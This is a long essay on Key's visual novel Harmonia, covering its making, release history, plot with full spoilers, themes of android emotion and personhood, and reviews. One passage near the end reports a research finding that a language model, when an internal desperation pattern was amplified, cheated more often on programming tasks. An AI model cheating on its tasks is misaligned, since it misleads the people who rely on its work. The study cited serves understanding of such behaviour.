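# Harmonia (2016): Key's visual novel about androids, a human and learned emotion

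## What Harmonia is and how it was made

*Harmonia* is a short science-fiction visual novel by the Japanese studio Key, which released it in English on 23 September 2016. Its publisher, Visual Arts, advertises it as the story of Rei, an android who wakes without emotions in a ruined world and learns to feel from Shiona, a girl who takes him in. Late in the story, the game reveals that Rei is actually human and that Shiona and everyone else in her town are androids. Any discussion of the game's treatment of machine feeling has to reveal this twist, and the text below gives away the whole plot, including the ending.

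A visual novel is a game that the player mostly reads. Text appears over painted backgrounds and drawings of the characters, accompanied by music and recorded voices, and the player clicks to bring up the next line. Many visual novels occasionally offer choices that change the course of the story. Visual Arts uses the name "kinetic novel" for those with a single fixed story, where the player controls only the pace. On *Harmonia*'s page in the online shop Steam, the company calls the form "not a novel, not an anime, not a game", though it is close to an illustrated book with a soundtrack. The form suits this plot because the reader has to share a character's mistake about himself for several hours, and without choices, no player can discover the truth early by taking a different path.

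Key is one of many brands within Visual Arts, an Osaka publisher. Developers who had left another company formed Key in July 1998 and made their name with *Kanon* (1999), *Air* (2000) and *Clannad* (2004), dramas known for making players cry. Fans call such a game a *nakige*, or "crying game". The word also appears in *Harmonia Full HD Edition now released!*, a notice of the 2024 edition on the fan site Fuwanovel.

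*Harmonia* has a prologue, eight chapters and an epilogue, and takes four to seven hours to read. Prototype, which brought the game to the Nintendo Switch, gives the upper figure on its *Harmonia* product page for auto mode, in which the text advances by itself at the default speed. Players who click through the text themselves tend to finish sooner. The price tracker Deku Deals lists five and a half hours, a figure from the playing-time site HowLongToBeat. At important moments, a full-screen illustration replaces the usual background and characters. Finishing the story unlocks a gallery of these illustrations and the music.

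### The premise and the four main characters

The story is set in a distant future, after a great war has covered the sky with ash and stripped the land of plants. The few survivors live in makeshift towns. Before the war, scientists had developed Phiroids, humanlike androids built to feel emotion and to be partners for humans. The first two generations ran on batteries. Later ones got their energy from food, as people do, which made them very hard to tell from humans. Manufacturers could also give a Phiroid artificial memories, so childless families bought Phiroid children and bereaved people ordered Phiroids with the memories of their dead. Within a little over ten years, there were nearly as many Phiroids as humans.

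Rei wakes in a derelict factory and remembers nothing. According to Game Ramble's review of *Harmonia*, he thinks he is a machine because broken Phiroids lie all around him and his right hand has no skin over its machinery. He also finds he has no emotions and supposes his makers abandoned him half-finished. He hides the hand in a glove and sets off to find people.

Shiona discovers him, names him and brings him to the church where she lives. She smiles at nearly everything, sings in the town square and describes other people's feelings as shapes and colours, which can make her hard to follow. Tipi, a little girl who lives in the town library, is usually in tears, and Shiona calls her the "blue girl". Madd, the burly owner of the general store, repairs broken tools from the factory's dump with surprising delicacy but loses his temper over trifles. Each of the three has one dominant mood,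 which on a first reading looks like ordinary cartoon characterisation.

Visual Arts has kept up the false premise that Rei is a robot in its advertising. The early English description, which Anime News Network (2016) reprinted the day before release, calls him a robot and uses "he". The Steam description also calls him a robot, but uses "it" for several sentences. In 2022 Prototype was still advertising "a robot boy and a human girl". The Steam description is carefully worded, though. It says that Rei's exposed machinery shows his production "likely" went unfinished, and that Shiona looks after him "thinking he was a human". A first-time reader takes the second phrase to mean that Shiona is mistaken, but Rei is human.

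### The makers

When Key announced *Harmonia*, it gave the theme in one word, "emotion" (Loo, 2015, *Clannad's Key Unveils Kinetic Novel Game Harmonia*). Kai, who had worked on *Clannad*, planned and directed the game, wrote the script with Tsuzuru Nakamura, and wrote the lyrics of both its songs. Jun Maeda, a founder of Key and its best-known writer, is not credited as a writer or composer.

In 2010, Nakamura entered a scenario called "Todoketai Melody", roughly "a melody I want to reach someone", in Visual Arts' Kinetic Novel Awards. *Harmonia*'s theme song has the same title, and much of the plot concerns a broken music box and its tune. *Harmonia* probably grew out of the contest entry, though the shared title and the music box are the only evidence.

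Itaru Hinoue designed the characters and drew the art. She had helped to found Key, had introduced the other founders to Visual Arts' president, and had designed the casts of *Kanon*, *Air* and *Clannad*, so many players associated the studio with the way she drew faces. *Harmonia* was her last work there. She announced her departure on the Tuesday before the game's Friday release, and Loo (2016) summarised her reasons in *Kanon/Clannad Designer Itaru Hinoue Leaves Visual Art's to Work Freelance*. Some of the art she made at the company never reached the public, and Key's games took so long that she worried throughout each project that her drawings would stay unseen or be forgotten. She also wanted to design characters for original anime and to try horror. She had handed in her resignation many times before but had always come back. She said at the time that she was more pleased with her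 art in *Harmonia* than in any of her other games, especially the faces.

The music is by Shinji Orito, another founder, with Ryō Mizutsuki and Tomohiro Takeshita. Orito composed "Todoketai Melody", sung by Ayaka Kitazawa, and Takeshita composed "Towa no Hoshi e" ("To the Eternal Star"), sung by Haruka Shimotsuki. Key sold both songs on a single at its anniversary festival in April 2015, almost a year and a half before it released the visual novel.

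### An English release first

Key had not planned that gap. It opened a teaser site on 1 April 2015, presenting *Harmonia* as a celebration of the studio's fifteenth anniversary, and intended to release the game that year. On 24 October it put the game on Steam Greenlight, where users voted for games they wanted the shop to sell. On 23 October, an English promotional video had announced that the English version would come out before the Japanese one, according to Hodgkins in *Visual Art's/Key Puts Harmonia Kinetic Novel Game on Steam Greenlight*.

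This release order was unusual for a Japanese studio whose audience was overwhelmingly in Japan. Visual Arts' president, Takahiro Baba, explained it the following year at Anime Central, an American fan convention. According to Martin (2016), in *The World's Biggest Visual Novels with Visual Art's*, Baba called the early English release an experiment to see how English-speaking players would react, and part of an effort to reach a wider audience. In another interview, he said he wanted to know how players abroad received the game before he released it in Japan. However, he told the press at the convention that Key did not plan to make games for Western tastes in the near future, beyond perhaps adjusting some details for foreign players.

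Baba had some reason to expect that they would. The American publisher Sekai Project had raised the money for an English *Clannad* on Kickstarter, and that version briefly reached third place on Steam when it came out in November 2015, as Pineda noted in *Visual Art's/Key Delays Harmonia Kinetic Novel Until Spring*. Even so, Baba and his colleagues admitted to Martin that they were surprised by how warmly Americans welcomed them, and Baba wondered how the fans knew Key's work so well.

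By then *Harmonia* had been delayed twice. The company attributed the first delay, to spring 2016, only to "unforeseen circumstances". The second came on 26 May 2016, and Ressler (2016), in *Visual Art's/Key's Harmonia Kinetic Novel Delayed Again*, quoted the company's reason: "a further enhancement of the original Japanese script and sound effects". At the convention Baba mentioned only the sound effects, which he did not like, and said that the main production work was finished. If Key was still revising the Japanese script four months before an English release, its translators had to work from a changing text, which may help explain later complaints about the translation.

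Baba told Martin that Visual Arts regarded its games more as works of art than as industrial products. He said the company held each game back until he and every creator were satisfied, and that he was sorry about the tears the delays caused among customers.

The English version finally went on sale on 23 September 2016. The Japanese version came out in limited numbers on 29 December at Comiket, a large comics fair held in Tokyo twice a year. It went on general sale in Japan on 26 May 2017, together with a soundtrack album and a set of piano arrangements called *Teneritas*.

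Key did not stick to *Harmonia*'s order of release. *Stella of The End*, a kinetic novel of 2022, came out in Japan a year before it came out abroad. Key released another kinetic novel, *Augment Protocol*, in Japan on 28 November 2025. Exactly a year later, Joshua (2026) reported in *Key's Augment Protocol Visual Novel Confirmed For English Steam Release* that an English version was coming.

### The later editions

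In the original game, Shiona, Tipi and Madd are voiced, but Rei, the player character, is not. Prototype added voices for Rei and twenty-six background characters in the Switch version, released on 20 October 2022. Players of this version can also switch the text between English, Japanese and Simplified Chinese at any time, though the audio is only in Japanese.

Visual Arts brought the same improvements to Windows on 24 April 2024 with the Full HD Edition, which also has touch controls and sharper images at 1920 by 1080 pixels. On the Steam page, *Harmonia Full HD Edition*, the company advertises the voices of Rei and the twenty-six others as new "for the first time". They were new to Windows, but the Switch version had included them for eighteen months.

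A less advertised change, to the text layout, affects the reading more. The 2016 game used what fans call the NVL layout, from "novel", in which paragraphs build up over the whole picture like a page of print. The Full HD Edition uses the ADV layout, from "adventure", which shows a few lines at a time in a box near the bottom of the screen. Fuwanovel also reported that the engine, the underlying software, changed from SiglusEngine to Luca System. Readers who prefer the page-like text can still buy the original on Steam, either separately or together with the new edition at a discount.

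There is no sign of a further edition in 2025 or 2026. Steam lists only these two, and the recent entries in Key's product list (*製品情報紹介ページ*) are for other games: an expanded *Loopers* and *Augment Protocol* in late 2025, then *anemoi* in April 2026. The product list is weak evidence on its own, because its entry for *Harmonia* gives only the 2016 English download and omits the 2022 and 2024 versions.

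### Key's other robot stories

Prototype introduced the Switch version as Key "once again" telling a "human and robot" tale, and the studio had made several by then. *Planetarian* (2004), the first game to carry the kinetic novel label, is about a scavenger in a deserted city who finds a robot still waiting for visitors at a planetarium. *Harmonia* followed twelve years later as Key's second kinetic novel. The sixth, *Stella of The End*, was written by Romeo Tanaka and follows a courier who must deliver a girl-shaped android named Philia through country full of bandits and hostile machines. Tanaka used the term "artificial ego" to distinguish what Philia has from artificial intelligence. All three games put a human and a machine together after a catastrophe. In *Planetarian* and *Stella of The End*, the reader follows the human and sees the machine from outside. In *Harmonia*, the reader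 seems to share the point of view of a machine studying the humans around it, but learns near the end that the protagonist is a human who has been observing machines.

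## How Rei learns emotion, and the discovery that he is human

### Rei's mistake

When Rei wakes in the factory, he has forgotten his own past but kept his general knowledge, including what Phiroids are and why people built them. He therefore takes the wrecks around him, his bare metal hand and his lack of feeling as signs that he is an unfinished Phiroid.

Rei's lack of feelings should have made him doubt that he was a Phiroid, since Phiroids are designed to have emotions. He explains the lack as a defect, and his hand seems to support this. If the factory stopped before covering the hand with skin, it may also have stopped before giving him emotions. But a human with an artificial hand who felt no emotion for some other reason would have noticed the same things on waking in that room.

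Rei's mistaken belief that he is an android also gives him a purpose. In his review for Fuwanovel, Palas writes that Rei believes he exists to make humans happy and cannot do so without emotions. Rei therefore sets out to find humans. After walking through abandoned country for several days without finding any source of energy, he collapses on the road, and Shiona takes him home to her church. Loo's summary of the 2015 announcement describes this as the moment when "the needle of Rei's clock begins to move".

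Rei cannot bear to sit idle in a human's house, so he begs Shiona to let him help. He also keeps his hand covered. The blog post *Harmonia (PC)* (2021) explains that Rei expects nobody to accept him once they know he is a Phiroid, and that he thinks he must maintain and repair his own body. His fear of rejection is an emotion, and so, arguably, is the longing for company that made him leave the factory. Rei doesn't recognize either as a feeling, probably because he thinks the longing is part of his programming.

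### Learning by colour

Shiona calls Madd "red and fiery" and Tipi "blue", and says that a certain melody makes her feel "orange". At first Rei does not understand her. The colours do not define the feelings, so he has to work out what each one refers to by watching people. Tipi is nearly always crying, so he can connect blue with tears, and he can connect red with Madd's shouting. Palas calls each of these characters a "monolith" of a single emotion and compares the early chapters to a fairy tale, where things are what they appear to be. The town is a good place to learn for someone who starts with no understanding of emotion, since each neighbour shows one feeling over and over.

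The lessons get harder when Rei has to learn that a person's manner doesn't always match their feelings. Madd confuses him by looking angry even when he is on friendly terms with Shiona. Shiona is harder to read than Madd because she smiles at almost everything. Palas credits Hinoue with drawing many slightly different expressions for her, so that the reader often can't tell what she feels either.

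Rei also has to recognise emotions in himself, as Operation Rainfall's reviewer points out, and he cannot learn that by watching the neighbours. Orange is the clearest case. He can see Shiona sing and smile, but he cannot see how the melody makes her feel, so he has to feel "orange" himself to know what it means.

### The music box

Shiona's brother composed the melody, and she keeps it in a music box that no longer plays. Rei wants to mend the box to repay her kindness. According to Palas, he also hopes the tune will make him feel orange. He reasons that because the melody causes a feeling in Shiona, it should cause the same feeling in him.

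Rei does not know how a music box works, so he goes to the town library for a book and meets Tipi, the blue girl. He comes back every day to read about the mechanism and the town, and Tipi quickly grows attached to him. The repair, which Rei sees as work on a machine, also has him spending time with other townspeople, especially Madd, the red man at the general store.

Once the box works again, Rei takes it to the town square and plays it while Shiona sings along. It suits the town, where, according to *Harmonia (PC)*, electricity is so precious that people have gone back to analogue devices wherever they can.

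A Spanish-speaking player commenting on the games database RAWG writes that from then on Rei, who knows nothing about feelings, wants everyone to smile because he has noticed that he feels good when other people do. If that is right, his theory was half wrong, because the good feeling comes less from the tune than from Shiona's pleasure in it. The feeling is his own, and he discovered it by helping someone, though it may not be the same one Shiona calls orange.

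The same player sees mending broken things as the central analogy in much of the story. It also applies to Rei, who believes he is a defective product and improves by repairing other people's belongings.

### The projector and the funeral

Rei next repairs a film projector for Madd, this time with help from the townspeople. TechRaptor's *Harmonia Review* describes the film Madd wants to see as the last one by the shop owner's brother, while another account of the plot identifies the director as his son. "Son" seems more likely, because the TechRaptor reviewer may have been thinking of Shiona's brother, the composer. Either way, the repair gives Madd back the work of someone in his family, much as the music box gave Shiona back her brother's song. It also gives Rei a reason to look past the red, because he learns that Madd, who shouts at everyone, wants to watch a relative's film.

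Rei's help is not always enough. He finds a badly injured man and rushes him to the church, but the man dies soon after they arrive. The whole town comes to the funeral. Rei worries about how Tipi will take the death even though she is somewhere else, whereas at the start of the story he had to see her tears to know that she was sad.

Rei tries repeatedly to visit Tipi, but Shiona keeps stopping him. When he reaches the library, Shiona comes too and speaks to Tipi in a way that seems cruel. Rei shouts at Shiona to shut up, makes her leave, and stays with Tipi overnight. In Shiona's vocabulary, he has turned red. He later learns that he misjudged Shiona's reasons, but his anger is real, and by now it is hard to believe that he cannot feel.

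### The attack and the reveal

Rei and Tipi wake to find that humans have got into the town and are killing the townspeople. They nearly kill Rei, but Shiona takes a bullet meant for him. She loses consciousness but survives. Rei carries her to the library, and the three escape through the sewers to the church. A lone man follows them there and sets off a grenade while Rei is fighting him. Shiona shields Rei from the blast.

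The explosion tears open her hand and exposes the machinery inside. TV Tropes, a fan wiki of storytelling devices, lists this picture as the story's big shock image. Afterwards, Rei realises that he has been human all along and that everyone else in the town is a Phiroid. His own mechanical hand is a prosthesis.

The picture pairs Shiona with Rei, who has hidden a similar metal hand under a glove since he arrived. It may also lead readers to repeat his mistake of treating a metal hand as proof of being a machine. Shiona's hand does not quite prove that she is one, but the case is much stronger because she has also survived a gunshot and a grenade. Even if she is a Phiroid, Rei could be another living in the same church, so other evidence is needed to show that he is human.

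### Testing the clues

Much of what Rei knows about himself would fit either an android or a human. The hand could belong to an unfinished android or to an amputee. The factory looks like a place where a Phiroid would be made, but the building where Rei woke also contains cryogenic pods, and in the game's history people slept in such facilities until the ruined land recovered. A man who had just come out of a pod might well be weak and confused among the dead machines. Rei could have collapsed on the road because he ran out of power or because he was hungry.

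Eating doesn't distinguish humans from Phiroids either, since the later Phiroids eat. According to TV Tropes, they also breathe and cry. The difference is therefore almost entirely internal, and it takes a serious injury to show it. That gives the story a good practical reason to use a grenade to reveal that Rei is human.

Rei's nightmare is the only clue that points firmly to his being human. He dreams that he is falling to scrap while he tries to comfort Shiona, and he worries that the dream is a diagnostic warning of a coming breakdown. TV Tropes treats the fact that he dreams as a sign that he is not a Phiroid. That is strong evidence if Phiroids never dream, but a first-time reader has little reason to assume that machines that can grieve and carry artificial memories don't dream. The dream's content is also misleading, because Rei sees his own body coming apart like a machine's, so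 the clue works best on a second reading.

TV Tropes also suggests, on weak grounds, that the characters have only one name each because they are Phiroids. Rei is human, and he too has only one name, because Shiona gave it to him.

The neighbours' fixed moods are better evidence about the town. Each neighbour keeps returning to the same feeling, while Rei goes from numbness to satisfaction, worry and rage over the story. A character who is always sad is a familiar type in fiction, but three characters each fixed in a different emotion start to look deliberate, and the explanation turns out to be how Phiroids work. A reader who noticed the pattern could suspect the town without suspecting Rei.

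### "A robot boy and a human girl"

Prototype's advertising line for the Switch version, "a robot boy and a human girl", reverses the two characters' identities, which is a reasonable way to avoid revealing the twist. Nintendo's British shop page carries the same line.

The publisher's text on Steam is less consistent. The story summary includes the qualifier "likely", but the character profile states as fact that Rei "had been abandoned mid-production", which is false.

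Two other phrases on the Steam page match what players learn by the end of the game, that Rei is human. In the summary, he sets out to obtain his "lost emotions", but an android whose makers never finished him would have no emotions to lose. In his profile, he wants to be with "another human", which makes sense only if he is human himself. Both phrases may be accidents of translation. In Loo's summary of the original announcement, Rei wakes "without emotional programming", which fits only the false story that he is an android.

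### What is left of the android who learns to feel

The Phiroids were built with emotions, so the revelation that Rei is human means that no android in the story learns to feel. Rei is the only character who had to learn, and he was more likely recovering his emotions than acquiring them for the first time.

It is less clear why Rei had lost his emotions. Amnesia may be part of the reason, as may his belief that he was a machine, which gave him grounds to dismiss every feeling he noticed. A broader explanation is that, in the game's account of the war, humans had gradually forgotten how to love. If Rei comes from that time, his emptiness may have been fairly common among humans.

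The reveal barely changes what Rei learned, but it changes who taught him. He still learned what blue meant by sitting with Tipi, and he still found that other people's happiness pleased him. He had believed that the townspeople were human experts on feeling and that he was a faulty machine. In fact, he was human, and the townspeople were machines who taught him to recognise his own emotions, with one of them giving him the words for what he felt.

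The discovery also changes how his devotion to service looks. Rei explained it as a Phiroid's built-in purpose, to make humans happy, but he had no such purpose, and the people he was helping were not human. He mended the music box and the projector because he wanted to, so those early chapters reveal more about his character than he knew. The plot does not support the idea that a machine without emotions could gain them by living among people, although that seems to be the advertised premise.

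### Palas's objections

Palas finds Rei unconvincing because he understands and describes his own condition too well for someone who cannot feel. His knowledge also comes and goes as the plot requires. He can explain what is wrong with everyone, including himself, except when it concerns the current chapter's theme. He often explains the world before the reader has had time to experience it.

The reveal answers the first part of the complaint quite well. A human who once had emotions, and who kept his general knowledge when he lost his memories, could easily know what grief or joy is supposed to be like and notice that his own seem to be missing. An android that had never felt anything would find this harder. The reveal doesn't answer the rest of the complaint, because amnesia might explain why Rei doesn't know some things, but not why the things he doesn't know change from chapter to chapter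 to suit the lesson.

Palas also objects that Rei hides his supposed identity though nobody explains or shows why discovery would be bad. Rei fears that nobody would accept him, but nothing in the early chapters suggests that the fear is justified. The attack later provides a reason to hide, since the humans who enter the town are killing Phiroids, but Rei could not have known about that when he put on the glove. The reveal also makes his secrecy ironic, because his neighbours were the Phiroids he wrongly believed himself to be, and they were probably the last people who would have rejected him for being one.

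The most damaging objection is to the twists, most of which come between the sixth and eighth chapters. Palas suspects that the writer lacked confidence in the twists, because other characters keep asking Rei whether he knew all along, and he keeps saying he did. Palas grants that this shifts attention from how the plot works to how the characters feel about it, and that the approach partly succeeds.

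However, this reading undermines Rei's honest mistake, which the plot depends on and the reader has shared for hours. If he really knew he was human, then much of his worry about breakdowns and exposure was either pretence or self-deception. Self-deception would be interesting and would suit a man who has been explaining away his own feelings since he woke up. But it would need a scene in which Rei works out why he preferred to be a machine, and according to Palas, the last chapters explain everything with very little discussion.

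## What the game says about machine feeling and personhood

The hurried last chapters also explain what keeps a Phiroid running and how the old world destroyed itself. Both bear on whether the machines who make up almost the entire town are people, a question that is hard to avoid after the reveal.

### How Phiroids work

Phiroids appeared when humanity was already in trouble. In Rei's account, the human population peaked at ten billion and then fell rapidly because of pollution, abnormal weather and conflict, among other causes. Visual Arts writes on Steam that Phiroids, as "new partners for the humans", promised better lives for everyone. People also put them to work, according to *Harmonia (PC)*. They have five senses and artificial skin but are mechanical inside.

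The switch from batteries to food made Phiroids more convincing, and after the war it probably also affected where they could live. Phiroids that eat can settle wherever humans can, without the source of electricity that battery models need nearby. Most of the town has no electricity, but the library has a solar-powered battery. Palas thinks Tipi works as the librarian simply because she is always sad and alone there. Tipi is an old battery model, so she may also live in the library because she can recharge there.

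Artificial memories met a different need. A widow who ordered a Phiroid with her husband's memories was paying for someone who remembered her, since she presumably already had photographs and letters to remember him by.

In the game's history, customers could buy a Phiroid child or marry a Phiroid adult, and humans never agreed on whether these machines were merchandise or relatives.

### How the old world ended

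In TV Tropes' account of the collapse, makers gave Phiroids the ability to love as the androids became popular, and more and more humans married them. These couples could not have children, so the birth rate dropped quickly. Over time humans forgot how to love, and with that how to empathise, and they began to find emotional Phiroids wasteful. Other humans protested against the way Phiroids were treated. The two human camps fought a war that ended in nuclear destruction.

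According to Vaporlens, a website that summarizes Steam reviews, some players found the idea that people forgot to cultivate love forced, along with the reasoning about late marriage and falling birth rates. The complaint is fair for some of these steps but too harsh for others.

There would be plenty of lonely and bereaved customers for Phiroids, but the supply is harder to believe. Even if humanity had shrunk to half its peak, factories would have had to make four or five hundred million Phiroids a year to match the human population as quickly as the story says. That is several times the number of cars the world makes now.

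Births could fall as a result, though less directly than the story suggests. Selling Phiroid children to families who could not have their own did not lower the birth rate, because those families would have stayed childless anyway. Only marriages to Phiroids could lower it, and a society that could copy memories and put people into cryogenic sleep could presumably have helped a human with a Phiroid spouse to have a baby. The population was also shrinking before Phiroids existed, so at most they made the decline worse.

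The weakest step is the claim that humans forgot how to love. People married Phiroids because they loved them, and living with an affectionate partner seems unlikely to make someone forget how. On a more generous reading, a partner built to please asks for so little that the human stops making an effort, and people who never raise children miss that practice too. But this would take generations, and it would more likely make people selfish than incapable of love. It also evidently didn't happen to the humans who sided with the Phiroids.

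If humans did lose their empathy, it makes sense that they would see Phiroids as a waste. But Phiroids in the game also eat, which suggests a stronger motive, because billions of them would be competing with humans for food on a poisoned planet.

A political conflict over how to treat such machines is plausible, and the writers deserve credit for making it a war between humans rather than a machine revolt. It is less clear how the two camps, who must often have lived in the same cities and even belonged to the same families, became powers that could fire missiles at each other. Shiona says that the people who launched the weapons felt no hesitation, and that revenge followed revenge until fire and ash covered the world in less than five days. The speed is believable, but the lack of hesitation is less so, because even a leader who loves nobody can be afraid to die.

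The history therefore works better as a fable than as a prediction. Humans stop loving and destroy almost everything, and two centuries later the machines they built to love them are still looking after one another in a small town.

### The dominant emotion

According to TV Tropes, each Phiroid has one dominant emotion and stops working if it loses it. Palas's description of each character as a "monolith" of one emotion supports the first claim, but he does not mention a shutdown, so that fan account is the only source for it.

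No company selling children to childless couples would want to build a daughter who had to be miserable to stay alive. TV Tropes also calls sadness Tipi's "last remaining emotion", which suggests that she once had others and lost them during her long wait. If so, Madd's anger may also be what is left of a fuller character, and the townspeople's fixed moods are a sign of age.

### Tipi's dilemma

Tipi is waiting in the library for her parents, who died about two hundred years ago. She is an old model, and her makers did not program her with the concept of death, so she still doesn't know that they aren't coming back. People usually get over a loss by accepting it, but Tipi cannot accept a death that she doesn't understand. By the rule of the dominant emotion, that inability has also kept her alive.

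Rei knows none of this, so he visits Tipi and tries to cheer her up, as a kind person would. Each time he succeeds, he puts her in danger. Shiona pretends to be jealous of Tipi, who is a child, and eventually locks Rei in the church. When he reaches the library anyway, Shiona tells Tipi with a calm smile that her parents are dead, and that she needs to grow up and accept that she will be alone for the rest of her life.

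The truth about the parents protects Tipi because it is painful, whereas in most stories with a dilemma like this, a comforting lie protects someone from a painful truth. Shiona does lie about her own motive, and her prediction that Tipi will always be alone is doubtful, since Rei is in the room with them. She could hardly have told Rei her real reason without revealing that Tipi was a Phiroid. Telling Tipi would also have been risky, since learning how much Shiona cared might have comforted her.

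Shiona's plan is safe only as long as Tipi cannot follow her advice. If Tipi really accepted her parents' death, she might stop grieving and die.

The best defence of Shiona is that Tipi was in no position to choose between a long sad life and a short happy one. Someone who doesn't understand death cannot agree to risk it, and as far as Shiona knew, the result would be permanent. But two hundred years of crying is a poor life to prolong, and Shiona never tries to find out what Tipi would want. She also takes away the one friend who makes that life better. Protecting Tipi would be easier to justify if it gave Shiona time to find another solution, but there is no sign that she was looking for one.

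The attack comes the next morning, before Rei has to choose between comforting Tipi and keeping her alive. Shiona had been cruel to protect the chance of a long life, and she now drops the act because, as TV Tropes explains, all three of them face certain death.

Tipi works out the reason for herself and forgives Shiona in the next chapter. This is surprising, because to understand what Shiona was protecting her from, Tipi has to understand that she could die. Either the writers forgot the limit they had set, or Tipi has learned something her makers left out. The second possibility would make her the closest thing in *Harmonia* to a machine that outgrows its programming, though she learns the meaning of death, not how to feel. Her forgiveness shows that she believes Shiona meant well, but it doesn't settle whether Shiona was right.

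### The deaths and the epilogue

After the grenade, the three survivors pack what they can and walk to the factory where Rei first woke, which still has a little power. There Tipi opens a digital library for Rei on a tablet, and she dies in his arms soon after.

Accounts differ on why she died. One plot summary says that her battery could no longer function. TV Tropes gives no cause, but the rule it describes about the dominant emotion suggests that she died because she was no longer sad. The battery explanation has better support because the summary states it outright, while the other is only an inference. The difference matters most for Rei, because if she died from no longer being sad, he helped cause her death by comforting her.

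Shiona's death has a clearer cause. The bullet she took for Rei damaged her internal parts, and she opens her shirt to show him the hole. Rei has spent much of the story mending other people's belongings, but he cannot save her. They live in the factory for a while before she too dies in his arms.

Rei lays both bodies in the building's cryogenic pods. Then he leaves with the music box to look for a world where humans and Phiroids can live together.

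In the epilogue, Shiona wakes in a facility, without her memories. The environment has recovered, and human civilization is prosperous and technologically advanced again. She learns that her rescuers found a music box with her. They take her back to the town, where humans and Phiroids now live side by side, and she meets Tipi, who has also lost her memories. When the music box plays, Shiona sings its song, which people all over the world now know.

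Rei had taken the music box away with him, so someone must have brought it back to Shiona. Rei probably did, because he knew where she lay. The song's fame suggests that he played it to the people he met on his travels, in which case his journey probably did some good. One player in the Vaporlens summary calls the ending happy but says it leaves many questions open. Another notes that a light novel (a short illustrated novel) continuing the epilogue came only with the first-press edition and has never been translated.

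### What makes someone a person

The plot's clearest position is that origin should not matter. For hours the reader believes that Rei is a machine and his neighbours are human, and their friendships are no less real when the reverse turns out to be true. TechRaptor calls the revelation "both nonsensical and completely pointless", but it does at least support this position. It also makes the killers human and their victims Phiroids. But the writers make their argument easier by making all the main Phiroids sympathetic, so the reader never has to decide whether a cruel one would have the same claim to be a person.

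Feeling is a less reliable test of personhood than it first seems. The Phiroids pass it, but the loveless humans of the old world fail it, and those humans were surely still people. So was Rei when he woke up believing he felt nothing. Shiona gave him a name and a home before he had shown her any emotion, so she evidently did not require feeling from him first.

The writers also never argue that the Phiroids' feelings are real. On Steam, Visual Arts states that they are capable of feeling emotion. A player's review of the Full HD Edition, quoted on the game-listing site Game Brain, describes them more cautiously, as androids that can "even mimic humans down to their emotions". The dominant emotion counts against mere mimicry, because a machine should be able to stop imitating an emotion without dying. If Tipi needs her sadness to function, the sadness has some role in how she works. That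 doesn't prove that she feels it, since a machine can also need a battery, which feels nothing.

Research on language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, offers a comparison that *Harmonia* itself does not make. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, found patterns inside the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent emotions such as desperation and affect what the model does. When the researchers artificially strengthened the desperation pattern, for example, the model became more likely to cheat on programming tasks. The researchers call such states "functional emotions" and say that they do not imply any subjective experience. Tipi's sadness raises the same problem, because an emotion can affect behaviour without the behaviour showing whether it is felt. However, the patterns in Claude mostly track the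 emotion relevant to the current passage, so they are not much like a mood that lasts for two hundred years.

The writers seem to value care most. Palas describes the story as partly about what bonds people together, whether as family, as lovers or as mankind, and Shiona twice shields Rei from death with her own body. Her treatment of Tipi is the best answer to a sceptic who says she was only working as designed, since manufacturers built Phiroids to be devoted to humans. To protect Tipi, another Phiroid, she lies to the human she loves, locks him up and lets him despise her, which her manufacturer is unlikely to have intended.

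Care is a better test of goodness than of personhood. The men who attack the town show their victims no care, but they are still people. *Harmonia* tends to blur this distinction. It makes a strong case that Shiona is better than the humans who attack her, and leaves the reader to conclude that she must be at least as much of a person.

### Whether the restored Shiona is the same person

The philosopher John Locke tied personal identity to memory, so that someone is the same person as far back as their consciousness reaches. By that standard, the Shiona of the epilogue is someone new. She has the old Shiona's body but none of her memories, including those of Rei.

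The idea that memories make someone the same person has odd results elsewhere in the story, though. It implies that a Phiroid with a dead man's memories is that man, but a factory could put the same memories into two Phiroids, and they couldn't both be him. The families who ordered such copies accepted a new body because it had the right memories, while players who are glad to see Shiona again rely on the opposite idea, accepting her without her memories because she has the right body.

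The song might show that something of the old Shiona has survived. People with amnesia often keep their skills, and Rei kept his general knowledge, so she could have remembered the melody while forgetting who wrote it. But by then the song is known all over the world, and she may have heard it after she woke.

The closest comparison in the story is Rei, who also woke in a strange building with no memory of his past. Nobody doubts that he was the same human being who had lived before, but the man the reader knows began that day, and even his name came from Shiona. In the epilogue, Shiona is likewise the same Phiroid, perhaps with the same temperament, but she is no longer the Shiona who loved Rei. She would not recognize him if he walked into the town square while she was singing.

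## How critics and players received it

Professional critics gave *Harmonia* middling scores, while players on Steam overwhelmingly recommended it. OpenCritic, a site that collects critics' scores, lists four reviews, all from the first four weeks after release. DualShockers and Gamer Escape gave the game 7 out of 10, Hardcore Gamer gave it 3 out of 5, and TechRaptor gave it 5 out of 10.

OpenCritic reports an average of 60 out of 100, though the four scores average 62.5. Without Gamer Escape's score, the average is exactly 60, so the site probably doesn't include that outlet in its "Top Critic Average". It ranks *Harmonia* in the 17th percentile, so about five in six of the games it has scored did better.

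Four reviews is a small sample, but other reviewers came to similar conclusions. Game Ramble scored the game 7.3. Operation Rainfall recommended it to visual novel readers and to anyone who wanted "a quick tear-jerker". Palas was more disappointed and thought Key had diluted its usual formula.

Reviewers' familiarity with Key's games seems to have affected their opinions. Operation Rainfall's reviewer had never read one of the studio's games before and enjoyed this one. TechRaptor's reviewer compared it with *Kanon*, *Air* and *Clannad* and ranked it among Key's worst. Gamer Escape called it a great entry point to the studio's catalogue but said it did not "raise the bar".

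### Caring about the characters

Most of the serious complaints are about the cast. TechRaptor's reviewer writes that the pleasure of a Key game comes from getting to know each character, but that these four stay "ciphers" for most of the story. DualShockers calls the story wonderful but the cast "not so wonderful". *Harmonia (PC)* finds that the characters' troubles pass too quickly for their resolutions to have much effect.

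Others still found the game moving. Operation Rainfall's reviewer finished it in four hours and felt that the tearful moments, both happy and sad, made the characters worth caring about. Marcus Estrada, reviewing it for Hardcore Gamer, found it less moving than Key's other work but still affecting for such a short game. The Spanish-speaking player in RAWG's *Harmonia reviews* says that Tipi only has to talk and you start to cry without knowing why. Even Palas, who thought there was too little time to bond with anyone, expected readers to want the characters to be happy by the end.

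The short running time that Game Ramble blames can't be the whole explanation, because *Planetarian* is just as short and TechRaptor's reviewer found it heart-wrenching. Nodal's recommendations page *Games Like Harmonia* gives a median playing time of 3.6 hours for *Harmonia* and 3.3 for the high-definition *Planetarian*.

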